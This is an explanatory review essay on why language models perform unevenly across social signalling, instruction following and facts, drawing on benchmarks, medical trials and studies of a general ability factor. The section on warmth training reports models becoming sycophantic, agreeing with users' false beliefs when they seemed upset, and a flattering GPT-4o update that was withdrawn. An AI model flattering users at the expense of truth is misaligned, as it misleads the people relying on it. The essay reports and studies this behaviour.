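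In one scenario, two people are meeting for the first time, and one of the possible responses is to bow at 180 degrees. All five models and all the human participants correctly picked the best response. But 71% of the participants ranked the bow last, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 ranked it second every time. A test that scored only the choice of best response would have missed this mistake. When asked about the bow afterwards, GPT-5.5 explained it as a sign of politeness, while one participant thought nobody would do it.

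Qi and colleagues argue that such failures are systematic, because a model that failed a communication question usually failed it in all three runs. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because they had turned off the randomness in the models' answers, so near-identical runs were to be expected.

Another problem with treating NICE as a test of social signalling is that a panel of experts stood in for the hearer. The human participants disagreed with the experts' ranking about 30% of the time. Some of those answers must have been mistakes, but others may have been reasonable views about manners.

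### Following instructions

A model can fail at following instructions simply because they arrive in pieces. Philippe Laban and colleagues showed this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025). They took tasks that models did well, such as writing a short program or solving a mathematics problem, and had a simulated user reveal each request in fragments, one message at a time. Maya might ask for her chairs the same way: "Could you get some chairs?", then "I need five", then "Not the ones with the broken legs."

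Researchers split requests into fragments and gave them to 15 models over several turns. Across six kinds of task and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores were 39% lower on average than when the models got the same request in one message. When the models got all the fragments at once, as a list, scores stayed at about 95% of the original level. So the fragments still contained what the models needed, and the drop came from spreading them over several turns.

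Laban and colleagues ran each conversation repeatedly, which let them measure both how good a model's best attempts were and how much its attempts varied. The best attempts got only about 15% worse, but the gap between good and bad attempts more than doubled. Models often guessed at missing details and gave a full answer too early, when a person would be more likely to wait or ask. They often stuck to that answer even after the user had supplied the real details.

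The models tested dated from early 2025 or earlier, so the 39% figure shouldn't be applied to current ones. The simulated user also didn't point out when an answer was going wrong, as most people would. Claude Opus 4.7's perfect score on NICE's multi-turn questions doesn't show whether the problem persists, because recognising a good next reply is easier than keeping track of a task over ten messages.

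The form of an instruction can matter too. In *Imperative Interference*, Mason (2026) studied the system prompt of Claude Code, a programming assistant. A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer places before the user's messages. Mason had it machine-translated into Chinese, French and Spanish, then used 22 short tests to measure how well four models followed it.

Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 85% in English and 74% in Spanish, while Mistral Medium 3.1 scored 73% in English and 79% in Spanish. The differences were much larger for single instructions. For example, Haiku always obeyed an instruction about keeping certain tools out of the routine for saving finished code in English and never in Chinese, while Gemini Flash 2.0 did the opposite.

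Mason then rewrote that instruction as a statement, listing the tools as "disabled" instead of forbidding their use. Differences between languages shrank by 81%, and Haiku now complied in Chinese every time. Mason attributes this to a command being a social act whose force varies between languages, whereas a statement of fact carries over more easily. If so, a model's handling of social signals would affect how well it follows instructions.

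The evidence for this is thin. The rewritten version also set the rules out as a plain list, so clearer layout could have produced the improvement. The effect came mostly from Haiku, and the statistical result (p = 0.045) would have missed the usual threshold if one more of the comparison tests had gone the other way. In some of the tests the model also judged its own obedience. (The paper gives the number of such tests as 7 in one place and 18 in another.)

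### Giving instructions that work

Users often realize what they wanted only when they see the first reply. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations*, used this observation to build a benchmark called ExpectBench. They searched 4.8 million real chatbot exchanges for follow-up messages that revealed what the first answer had lacked. If Maya asked for a dinner menu and then wrote "one of them can't eat nuts", her follow-up would become a criterion. A new model would be given only her original request, and its menu would score badly if it contained nuts.

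Each answer gets a score from 1 to 5 on each criterion. GPT-4o did best with an average of 2.72, and five small models scored between 2.00 and 2.69. All of them did better on coherence than on compliance with the user's constraints or on practicality. Mistral-7B, for example, scored 2.77 for coherence, 2.24 for compliance and 2.26 for practicality.

The overall scores are low partly because of how Li and colleagues built ExpectBench, which tests for things users found missing from an earlier answer. Some of the criteria were also impossible to know in advance. Even with ten guesses about what a user would want, the best model anticipated only about 40% of it. In Maya's case, a sensible friend of the host would ask about allergies, but a model that asked instead of producing a menu would probably score badly.

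The order of the scores is more informative, since they all come from the same kind of material and the same judge. The judge was GPT-4o itself, though its scores on a sample of 283 criteria closely followed those of human raters. Answers scored higher for coherence than for practicality, and extra training didn't remove the difference. When the researchers trained an add-on for Llama-3.1-8B that predicts what users want, the model's coherence score rose by 0.35 and its practicality score by 0.14.

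The paper appeared in July 2026, but its results are for older or smaller models. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the others have at most nine billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems. A better test of practicality would also have someone follow the advice, because the judge in ExpectBench can tell that a menu contains nuts but not whether the soufflé will rise.

### Facts, and what counts as an error

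Even the best models of 2026 make many mistakes when reporting what a picture shows. GPT-5.6 Sol Max misread a third of the clocks in ClockBench, and Gemini 4 Carbon failed at least one of three attempts on 36% of the scientific-image tasks in VIALS-AA.

On questions in words, a model's error rate depends heavily on how the test treats "I don't know". *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of 6,000 questions that Artificial Analysis released in November 2025, records wrong answers separately from refusals to answer. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, with just over half of the questions right. It gave wrong answers to 88% of the rest and declined the others. Its error rate could therefore be reported as about 40% if only wrong answers count as errors, nearly half if refusals count too, or 88% if it is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right.

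Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation*, show how far two measures can differ within one project. They wrote questions about Chinese rules on assisted reproduction and put them to eight models between July and September 2025. Eighty were multiple choice, with five options and sometimes several right answers. To be marked correct, a model had to select all the right options and no wrong ones. The other 906 were open questions of the kind a patient or doctor might ask. An answer to these counted as an error if it contained false information or contradicted the rules.

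DeepSeek-R1 failed 30% of the multiple-choice questions but made errors in only 3% of its open answers. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures were 29% and 4%. Both sets of questions came from the same rules, so differences in subject knowledge are very unlikely to explain the gap. In an open answer, a model can leave out details it would get wrong, but a multiple-choice question requires it to judge every option.

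The low error rates are also less exact than they look. A specially trained model scored the open answers, and on this measure it was right about 90% of the time. It therefore can't reliably distinguish a model with a 3% error rate from one with 4%, though it can distinguish either from the smallest version of DeepSeek-R1, which made errors in 19% of its answers.

### Good advice without sympathy

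Xu and colleagues scored each open answer on several qualities, so their results show how the same answer can do well at one level and badly at another. The percentages below are shares of all 906 answers.

| Model | False or against the rules | Identified the problem | Gave practical suggestions | Showed empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3% | 87% | 95% | 2% |
| Jingyiqianxun (a medical model) | 3% | 90% | 92% | 32% |
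| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4% | 81% | 91% | 14% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8% | 52% | 72% | 12% |

DeepSeek-R1 gave practical suggestions most often and showed empathy least often, even though a phrase such as "I understand how you feel" was enough to count as empathy. In the octopus story, by contrast, the social part was easy and the practical part was hard.

But a low empathy score doesn't mean that a model is incapable of empathy. Some of the questions took the point of view of clinic staff or members of an ethics committee, who don't need sympathy. Nobody had asked the models to be kind, so the table shows only their default behavior. The Turing test showed how much a line or two about tone can change that behavior.

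In their answers, the models also left out regulations they could recite when asked for them directly. GPT-4 Turbo cited a rule or principle in 7 of its 906 answers. Xu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 cited a source in 81% of its answers, even though they describe poor citation as universal.

In this study, a suggestion counted as practical if the scoring model thought so. No patient tried to follow it.

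### When members of the public use the model

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Andrew Bean and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a randomised trial of how real people use language models' medical advice. The researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain written descriptions of medical situations and asked what condition might be the cause and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

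When given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The models' medical knowledge therefore did little to help the people who consulted them. People left out symptoms that the model needed. A model might also mention the right condition among several others, and the person would choose the wrong one. In an extreme case, two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

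The comparison between models working alone and models working with people isn't quite like for like. A model working alone received the whole description at once, neatly written, while a model working with a person received whatever that person thought to type, often over several messages, which Laban and colleagues found very damaging to performance. But this difference is also the point of the trial, because patients don't arrive with a neat summary of their own case.

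A less noticed result in the top row is that the models named a relevant condition far more often than they chose the right course of action, even when they had all the information and no member of the public was involved.

Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with simulated patients, and found that neither the simulations nor standard medical exam questions predicted how people would fare. The trial's models are now old, and its participants were acting out a situation rather than worrying about their own health. Newer models might ask better questions, but higher exam scores wouldn't show that they do, because the old models already scored high.

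### What happens when a model learns to be warm

The trial compares success at different levels without changing any of them. Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher went further in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025). They further trained five models, including GPT-4o, on replies written in a warmer and more sympathetic style. Then they compared each model with its original version on questions with right answers, covering topics such as general knowledge, medicine and conspiracy theories.

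The warm versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher. They were also more likely to agree when a user stated a false belief, especially if the user sounded sad. This tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth is called sycophancy. A test of social signalling alone won't catch it, because a sycophantic reply can still seem fitting to the hearer.

Because any further training can damage a model, the researchers tested whether warmth was behind the drop in accuracy by training some of the models in the same way on cold replies. These models stayed about as accurate as before. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. They had kept most of their knowledge but were less likely to use it when answering someone who was upset or mistaken.

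This is the strongest evidence here that one level can affect another, because the researchers deliberately changed the social level by making the tone friendlier, and errors at the factual level became more likely. In Maya's note, by contrast, the wrong number of guests did not affect the friendly tone.

Warmth may not always reduce accuracy. The training examples rewarded kindness but never kindness combined with a correction. People often manage both, as when a good doctor gently tells a frightened patient that the diet they read about won't cure them. That doesn't show that training can teach models to do both, and these models date from 2025 or earlier.

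The problem also occurs in deployed models. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model so flattering and agreeable that users complained.

### Why the scores can't be ranked against each other

These tests use different scales, so their results don't establish that models are best at social signals, worse at facts and worst at instructions. In the Turing test, a score of 50% means that judges can't tell the model from a person. On NICE, a model that ordered the responses at random would score about 17%, since three responses have six possible orders. On the multiple-choice questions about assisted reproduction, picking a set of options at random would succeed about 3% of the time. The lowest possible score on ExpectBench is 1.

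The people used for comparison differ just as much. Models beat world-champion debaters at persuasion but lost to 14 educated adults on questions about communication. The two experiments also used different tasks, so the results don't show that persuasion is the easier skill. ExpectBench has no human score, so nobody knows whether a thoughtful person would get 4 out of 5 or 2.8 on the same requests.

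Judges took GPT-4o for a human in 21% of its Turing-test games, and it averaged 2.72 out of 5 on ExpectBench. Even though both scores come from the same model, they can't be converted to a common scale to show whether it is better at chatting or at meeting requests. The test conditions also differed. GPT-4o had no persona in the Turing test, and ExpectBench used only requests that had already left someone dissatisfied.

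Comparisons within a single experiment are safer than comparisons across experiments. Ibrahim and colleagues could attribute a rise in errors to warmth because the questions stayed the same, and Bean and colleagues could measure how much worse users did than the model because both faced the same medical cases. Neither experiment ranks the three levels.

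## Why human competence is expected to be uniform

Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly matched the best human expert on college-level charts and diagrams, yet it misread two thirds of ClockBench's clocks. A person with those results would worry a doctor. People seldom spell out the expectation behind that reaction, but it amounts to an argument:

1. In people, abilities go together.
2. So a person's success at one level of language use is evidence of ability at the others.
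3. We can judge whatever talks like a person in the same way.
4. Therefore a fluent system should be competent throughout.

Even if all three premises are true, they don't establish the conclusion. Evidence of an ability only makes the ability more likely, and how much more likely depends on how strongly abilities are correlated.

### How closely human abilities go together

In 1904, the British psychologist Charles Spearman examined children's school grades and found that those who did well at one mental task tended to do well at others, as *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* recounts. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold and have since found it in many cultures and populations.

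People's scores on different mental tests are moderately correlated. The average correlation across a wide range of tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, according to Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. A correlation of 0 means that one score doesn't help predict the other, and 1 means that it determines the other exactly.

Suppose scores on a vocabulary test and an arithmetic test have a correlation of 0.5, and both follow a bell curve. Tom does better than 84% of people on the vocabulary test, which puts him one standard deviation above the average. The best prediction for his arithmetic is half a standard deviation above the average, or better than about 69% of people. But he still has a 28% chance of being worse than average at arithmetic. His vocabulary is a reason to expect decent arithmetic, but not much of a reason to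 trust him with work that requires it.

Spearman thought that a single general factor, which he called *g*, lay behind the correlations. Statisticians can estimate it with the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between people. If K tests all correlate with each other at r, that sum captures a share of (1 + (K − 1)r) / K. For ten tests that correlate at 0.5, the share is 55%. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* reports that the share is typically 40–60% for real sets of tests. The rest of the variation comes from narrower abilities, the peculiarities of particular tests and measurement error.

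The manifold also depends on which tests go into it. *g versus c* describes an archive with hundreds of correlation tables from IQ tests, many of which include low, zero or negative values. In *Fluid intelligence is related to capacity in memory as well as attention*, fewer than half of the correlations reached 0.1. The researchers expected this because they had deliberately included some tasks that had little to do with reasoning.

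The positive manifold supports the second premise only indirectly. The premise requires competence with social signals, instructions and facts to be correlated, but most intelligence tests have questions with right answers. They don't check whether a person's condolences are fitting or whether anyone could follow her directions to the station.

Spearman also suspected that abilities go together more closely in people with low ability than in people with high ability. He compared the mind to a steam engine, which doesn't go twice as fast on twice as much coal. If he was right, the top performers whom developers compare with their models would have the least uniform abilities. But *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood* found little evidence of this pattern in children, so it would be unwise to draw strong conclusions from his idea.

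### Why do they go together?

Psychologists still disagree about what produces the correlations. Some think that *g* is a real capacity that people use in every test. Others favor the sampling model, in which any two tests draw on some of the same basic processes. For example, a vocabulary test and an arithmetic problem both require reading. According to *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, this model implies that the correlations would disappear if each test could measure only one process. A third possibility is that abilities help each other grow, as when a child who reads well learns more history.

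These explanations fit the same human data but have different implications for machines. If *g* is a single capacity, a system that writes excellent proofs presumably has a lot of it and should be able to read clocks too. On the sampling model, success at one task carries over to another only if the system uses some of the same processes for both. A person may well use the same spatial sense for geometry and for clocks, but a language model can write a geometry proof from text alone, while reading a clock requires it to locate two hands in a picture. If abilities correlate in people because they helped each other grow in childhood, that gives no reason to expect the same correlation in a system that had no childhood.

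### People whose abilities come apart

Some people's abilities are far more uneven than a moderate correlation between abilities would suggest. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) describes people with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all their ability to speak and understand speech, typically after a stroke. They may still be able to play chess, solve arithmetic problems, reason about cause and effect and handle complex social situations.

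Aphasia shows that a person can think without much language. But to challenge the inference from good language to good thinking in chatbots, we need an example of someone who speaks well and reasons badly. The usual candidates are people with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition in which a small piece of chromosome 7 is missing. They are often talkative, with a good vocabulary, but their IQ scores are usually well below average, and many find it very hard to copy a simple pattern with blocks.

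Early accounts of Williams syndrome described the language of people with the condition as intact. Later research found that their language usually lags behind that of other people their age and seems strong mainly in comparison with their much weaker spatial skills. A stranger could easily overestimate what someone with Williams syndrome can do, but the condition isn't a clear example of normal language without normal thought. In humans, the evidence for thought without language is much stronger than the evidence for language without thought.

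Savants have an extraordinary skill and a serious disability. Kim Peek, who inspired the film *Rain Man*, knew thousands of books by heart but needed help getting dressed.

Expertise is a far more common exception. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master did far better than a beginner when the position came from a real game, but had little or no advantage when the pieces were placed at random. His excellent memory was specific to chess, but someone who had seen only the test with real positions would have expected him to be good at remembering other things too, such as shopping lists.

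This is consistent with the first premise, which claims only a tendency. But it shows that abilities don't have to occur together, even in people, so we need separate evidence about whether they do in a new kind of system.

### Why fluent speech is good evidence about people

Most of what people say draws on more than language. Mahowald and colleagues give the example "You're 15, you can't go to a bar", which requires some knowledge of the law and a small deduction. Listeners therefore learn a good deal about a speaker's mind from ordinary conversation.

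Suppose Maya's boiler starts leaking, and she must decide whether to let a dinner guest she barely knows try to fix it. He explains clearly how to do it. Suppose also that 20 of every 100 such guests can repair a boiler, and that 16 of those 20 could explain the repair this clearly, but only 8 of the other 80 could. Then 24 of the 100 guests could give such an explanation, and 16 of those 24 can do the repair. His explanation therefore raises the chance that he can fix the boiler from 20% to 67%.

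When someone explains a repair well, that is good evidence that they can do it, because most people who can't do a repair have never had a reason to learn the words for it. There are exceptions, as in some student essays, but people find it hard to bluff at length.

A chatbot can easily write clear advice that doesn't work. Suppose Maya asks a chatbot how to fix her boiler, and its advice about boilers like hers works 20% of the time but is just as clearly written when it fails. After reading the advice, Maya should still put its chance of working at 20%. The chatbot's advice might instead work 95% of the time, but she would have to learn that from something other than how well it reads, such as a record of earlier repairs.

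The second premise holds for people because good explanations and real ability usually come from the same experience. The third premise is the same inference without that condition.

### Knowing a language and using it

Mahowald and colleagues distinguish two kinds of competence that are easy to confuse in a fluent speaker. The first, formal linguistic competence, is command of a language's rules and patterns. It includes knowing to say "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", even though "cabinet" is singular and closer to the verb. It also includes knowing oddities, such as that "a days" is wrong but "a beautiful five days in New York" is fine.

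Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world. Mahowald and colleagues discuss four abilities it requires: formal reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation as it unfolds, and understanding other people. None of these is specific to language.

Communicating social signals, instructions and facts depends on both kinds of competence. Tom's grammar was perfect when he promised Maya eight chairs from the shed, but the shed held only six. Readers notice formal competence first because it makes a reply fluent, but they can't tell from it whether there are enough chairs.

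The distinction rests on evidence from the brain. Language relies on a network of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left side. In brain scans, this network responds when people hear, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, work through a logic problem, read computer code or interpret facial expressions. People with global aphasia, who have lost almost all language, can still do much of this other thinking, which supports the evidence from the scans.

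Mahowald and colleagues identify a fallacy they call "good at language -> good at thought", the assumption that whoever produces long, coherent text must also have rich knowledge and reasoning ability. The assumption that a system that thinks badly must be bad at language is logically equivalent. A critic who concludes that a chatbot doesn't really know English because of the misread clocks is therefore making the same mistake as an enthusiast who concludes that it can tell the time because its English is good.

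In one of their examples, models of the time had one kind of competence with a sentence pattern but not reliably the other. They recognised the correct form of sentences such as "the better the syntax, the better the semantics", but when told that the syntax had improved, they could have trouble concluding that the semantics had too.

That example is probably out of date, as are many of the reasoning failures reported in the paper, whose latest version is from April 2024. The general pattern has held up better. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reviews more recent experiments and finds that they broadly support the distinction between formal and functional competence.

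*The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects to the argument from the brain on the grounds that language and thought could use separate mechanisms in an adult without having developed separately. A child, for example, learns the word "hot" while learning about stoves. This seems right, and it explains how the inference from speech to thought can work so well in people even though a stroke can separate the two. But it doesn't support the same inference about a model, which doesn't learn language through a childhood like this.

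### Does a fluent model at least know grammar as people do?

Even fluency may arise differently in models than in people. Lappin describes an experiment by Lakretz and colleagues (2022) on sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car." The model has to choose "holds" rather than "hold". Seven older models were almost perfect on a shorter version without "near the cabinet", but scored below chance when those three words were added. People generally do better than the models on the longer sentences.

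Two years later, Lampinen noticed that participants in such experiments had received instructions and the models hadn't. He gave Chinchilla, a DeepMind model, two example sentences before each test. The small version then did at least as well as people, and the large version beat them on nearly all sentence types.

According to Lappin, long, tangled sentences are much easier for a model than for a person because people have limited memory and cope by filtering out most of what they hear, while a model can refer back to every word in the text. If so, perfect grammar in a long sentence is weaker evidence of careful thought when it comes from a chatbot than when it comes from a person, who would have found the sentence hard to write.

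### Better at everything, but not equally good at everything

As with people, models that are better than others at mathematics are usually better at programming too. This pattern is sometimes used to defend the third premise, but it compares models with each other and doesn't show whether any one model's abilities are even.

Consider three invented models and three tests:

| | Test A | Test B | Test C | Gap between best and worst |
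|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Model 2 | 75 | 55 | 45 | 30 |
| Model 3 | 90 | 70 | 60 | 30 |

Scores on the three tests correlate perfectly. A model that beats another on Test A beats it by the same amount on the other two, and a single factor accounts for all the variation between the models. Yet each model scores 30 points lower on Test C than on Test A. If the scores were percentages of clocks read and problems solved, Model 3 would still be excellent at one task and mediocre at another.

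A search for a general factor can't detect this unevenness because it usually starts by subtracting each test's average from the scores on that test, which leaves only the differences between models. If every model scored 20 points lower on Test C, every model would be more uneven, but the correlations between tests wouldn't change.

People's abilities are uneven too. Nearly everyone is better at recognising faces than at multiplying eight-digit numbers. This is consistent with the positive manifold, the finding that people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others. IQ tests don't show such differences because they score people relative to each other, so the average person gets 100 on every part. Human competence looks uniform partly because we measure it by comparing people with other people.

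So, given the correlations across models, a chatbot that is better than another at mathematics is probably better at programming too. But the correlations don't show that a chatbot with expert skill in mathematics has expert skill in programming, or even ordinary skill at reading clocks.

### The general factor in models

Several studies have found a strong general factor among models, though an early analysis by Ryan Burnell and colleagues in 2023 found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Ilić and Gignac used scores downloaded in March 2024 from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They started with 3,862 models, many of them near-copies of each other, and cut these down to 591. A general factor across all twelve tests accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores. The researchers left open whether it reflected something like intelligence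 or only what the models had learned.

Later results are similar. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models' scores on ten well-known benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation. The paper treats this partly as a weakness of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure much the same thing.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) examined how the factor changed over time. The main analysis included 19 models and five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. A single factor accounted for 90% of the variation.

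Much of this came from progress over time. The models ranged from Llama 2, released in 2023, to the reasoning models that began to appear in late 2024, and newer models are better at almost everything. In the same way, shoe size correlates with vocabulary in any school that takes children from 5 to 18, because both increase with age. When Krakauer subtracted the trend over time from each benchmark, the factor's share fell to 77%. Five human tests that correlated with one another at 0.5 would give 60%, so the models' scores still correlated more strongly than people's usually do.

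The "fall" in Krakauer's title is much less certain. On four of the benchmarks, the factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among models from the next six months, and 64% among later models. But the last figure comes from only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to confirm a change. Even random scores for four models on four tests would produce a factor that accounts for around 60% of the variation.

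Krakauer also removed the general factor from the scores. The ten remaining correlations averaged −0.24, and seven of them were negative. An average of about −1/4 would appear whatever the models are like, because the five benchmarks contributed almost equally to the factor. Once it is removed, each model's remaining scores have to add up to about zero, so a model that is above zero on one benchmark must be below it on others. The average is therefore not evidence for Krakauer's interpretation, which is that the models have specialised abilities beneath the general one.

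The benchmarks for competition mathematics and advanced science stayed together, as did those for school arithmetic and programming. The same pairs had the highest correlations when Krakauer removed only the trend over time. This suggests at least two clusters of ability, even among tests that all have checkable answers.

The main limit on this work is that Krakauer's five benchmarks all have checkable answers. None of them tests whether a reply is fitting or whether a person could act on it, so they can't show that a model with a high general factor is good at comforting someone or explaining how to fix a boiler. Developers also work hard to raise scores on well-known benchmarks, so scores on these tests may correlate more strongly than performance on the tasks people bring to a chatbot.

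### Are people more even than models?

*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) seems to offer a direct comparison of models and people. It covers 15 mental functions in four areas: metacognition (keeping track of one's own thinking), self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness. The study tested 18 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, and gave 153 of the questions to 36 people (12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 engineers).

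The best model scored 66.8 overall, almost the same as the engineers' 66.7, while the median model scored 57.9. Li and colleagues also report an average range of 9.44 points for the human groups and 45.27 for the models, and conclude that human performance is much more stable.

Those two numbers measure how far apart the groups, or the models, were on the same function, averaged over the functions. In the table of invented models, this is the gap between the top and bottom of a column. They don't measure the unevenness of a typical person or model, which is the gap along a row. On an average function, the weakest model was far behind the strongest, which isn't surprising when the 18 include both small models such as Qwen3-8B and leading ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

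These figures don't show that people are more alike than models. The human figure compares three averages of 12 people each, while the model figure compares 18 individual models. Averages vary much less than individuals, and three of anything usually span a smaller range than 18. If individual people differed from each other exactly as much as the models did, with scores on a bell curve, the three group averages would span only about 6 points, which is less than the actual range.

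The scores for each area come closer to measuring unevenness, and by this measure people were no more even than models. On the questions that people also answered, the typical model had a gap of about 17 points between its best and worst areas. Li and colleagues don't give the corresponding gap for people, but their comparisons with the median model imply that every human group scored at least 17 points higher on metacognition than on social awareness. The human figure is approximate because some totals in the paper's text differ from those in its tables.

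People's uneven scores across areas don't show that people are jagged, because the areas may not be equally difficult. One social question is whether it is acceptable in Australia to wear a formal dress to a casual gathering at a friend's house. People who disagree with the answer key on questions like this will get low scores for social awareness, even if they have good manners. If an area is harder for people, a model that does worse in it to the same degree isn't jagged.

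The models do look uneven when measured against people in this way. The median model scored below the weakest human group on metacognition and self-awareness, but above the strongest on social and situational awareness. This comparison is better evidence of jaggedness than the figure of 45.27.

The models' scores on different functions weren't always positively correlated, either. Correlations ranged from −0.70 to 0.91, so there was no positive manifold. Some of the negative correlations may reflect the tests more than the models. For example, to measure a stable self-image, Li and colleagues asked a model the same personal question, such as its favourite ice cream flavour, in ten separate conversations and gave higher scores for more consistent answers. It isn't obvious that a better chatbot should answer such questions more consistently.

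The group averages also hide how uneven each person's scores were. If one engineer scores 90 on metacognition and 50 on social awareness, and another scores 50 and 90, the average is 70 on both. Li and colleagues reported averages to reduce the variation between individuals. This is reasonable for describing what people in general find easy or hard, but the argument for uniform competence is about individuals.

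To find out whether a person's abilities are more even than a model's, researchers would have to rescale each test so that the average person got the same score on all of them, then compare each person's scores with each model's. They would also need far more questions. AwarenessBench gave people only 10 to 20 questions on most functions. With 10 questions, a person who gets 70% right in the long run will often score 50% or 90% by luck, so even someone with uniform abilities would look uneven.

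## Why training produces uneven models

A language model learns first by predicting the next word, and then from conversations and scored answers, whereas a child learns to talk, follow directions and tell the time over the same few years, largely from the same people. As a result, some tasks are easy for the model for reasons that have little to do with how hard people find them. Researchers have proposed several causes of this unevenness, and each would produce different failures.

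### Common answers are easier than rare ones

Pre-training teaches a model to favour words that people often write in a given context. The model keeps this preference even when the right answer is an unlikely string of words.

A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "stay" becomes "fgnl". A person decodes a message by moving each letter back 13 places, which is the same work whether the result is an ordinary sentence or nonsense. But when a model has decoded half a message, that text also strongly affects which word it predicts next. If the correct word is an unlikely one, the model may write a likelier word instead.

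In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues predicted such errors from the way models are trained. They expected models to do better when the right answer was likely text and when the task was common. Their experiments supported both predictions. For example, models reversed a list of words more accurately when the reversed list was a likely sequence.

*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on an early version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model (a model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers). The model decoded 92% of the ciphers whose answers were most likely and 47% of those whose answers were least likely. It had much less trouble with rare tasks. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 100% for first letters, though it wrote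 far more intermediate text when using second letters.

Those figures are old, but DeepSeek-R1 showed signs of the same preference in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025). It decoded a message correctly but kept questioning its answer because the text "does not make sense in English". When it had to encode a message, which always produces nonsense, it wrote correct steps and then a wrong final answer. These are single examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

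In a more recent test, *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave five models 80 short programming problems. The best models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript, but no model solved more than about 11% in any of five esoteric languages, invented mostly as curiosities. The code-sharing site GitHub had about 685,000 projects tagged Python, 2,028 tagged Brainfuck and 11 tagged Shakespeare, a language whose programs read like the script of a play.

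These languages are rare, and their inventors also made them awkward to use. Brainfuck, for example, has just eight commands. A follow-up study helps to separate these two explanations. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, let models run their code and see the results. GPT-5.4, which had solved 2.5% of the Brainfuck problems from the documentation alone, solved 79 of the 80. It often wrote a Python program that generated the Brainfuck code, and when the researchers forbade this, it solved only 29.

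The model did best when it could work through a common language, which fits the frequency explanation. But rarity didn't predict which esoteric languages were hardest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 15% of the problems in Brainfuck, the most common of the four languages in the follow-up, but all of them in Whitespace, which had only 125 projects.

If how often something appears in the training data affects performance, models should fail more often when the right answer is unusual or the task is a rare variant of a familiar one. For example, a model should be more likely to fail at stating a truth that contradicts what people usually write than at writing a conventional thank-you note.

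### Letters inside a word are hard to see

A model never receives the letters of a word directly. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that most developers first cut text into tokens with a method called byte-pair encoding. The method starts with single characters, finds the pair that most often occurs side by side, and joins it into a new token. After many thousands of repetitions, common words and parts of words are single tokens. Each token has a number, and the model receives only these numbers.

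"Strawberry" might arrive as three numbers that stand for "st", "raw" and "berry". Nothing about the number for "berry" shows that it contains two r's, so the model has to learn this from text that happens to spell the word out. For *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025), researchers asked GPT-4o to count the r's in 7,790 English words, and it often failed. (The paper gives the first piece of "strawberry" as "str", which would add a fourth r.)

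Tokens make letter counts harder to learn, but not impossible. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that the count for a word is the sum of the counts for its tokens, here 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. Since a model has a fixed list of tokens, it could in principle learn the number of r's in each and add them up.

*Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the most direct evidence that tokens matter. It compares five pairs of models. In each pair, one model reads tokens and the other reads bytes, which are single characters in English text.

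| Task | Models that read tokens | Models that read bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Spell a real word | 52–82% | nearly 100% |
| Spell a random string | 99–100% | 99–100% |
| Insert a letter into a word | 17–32% | 99–100% |

The token models spelled random strings better than real words, even though real words are far more common. This is probably because random strings contain few common sequences, so the tokenizer splits them into short pieces, many of them single letters.

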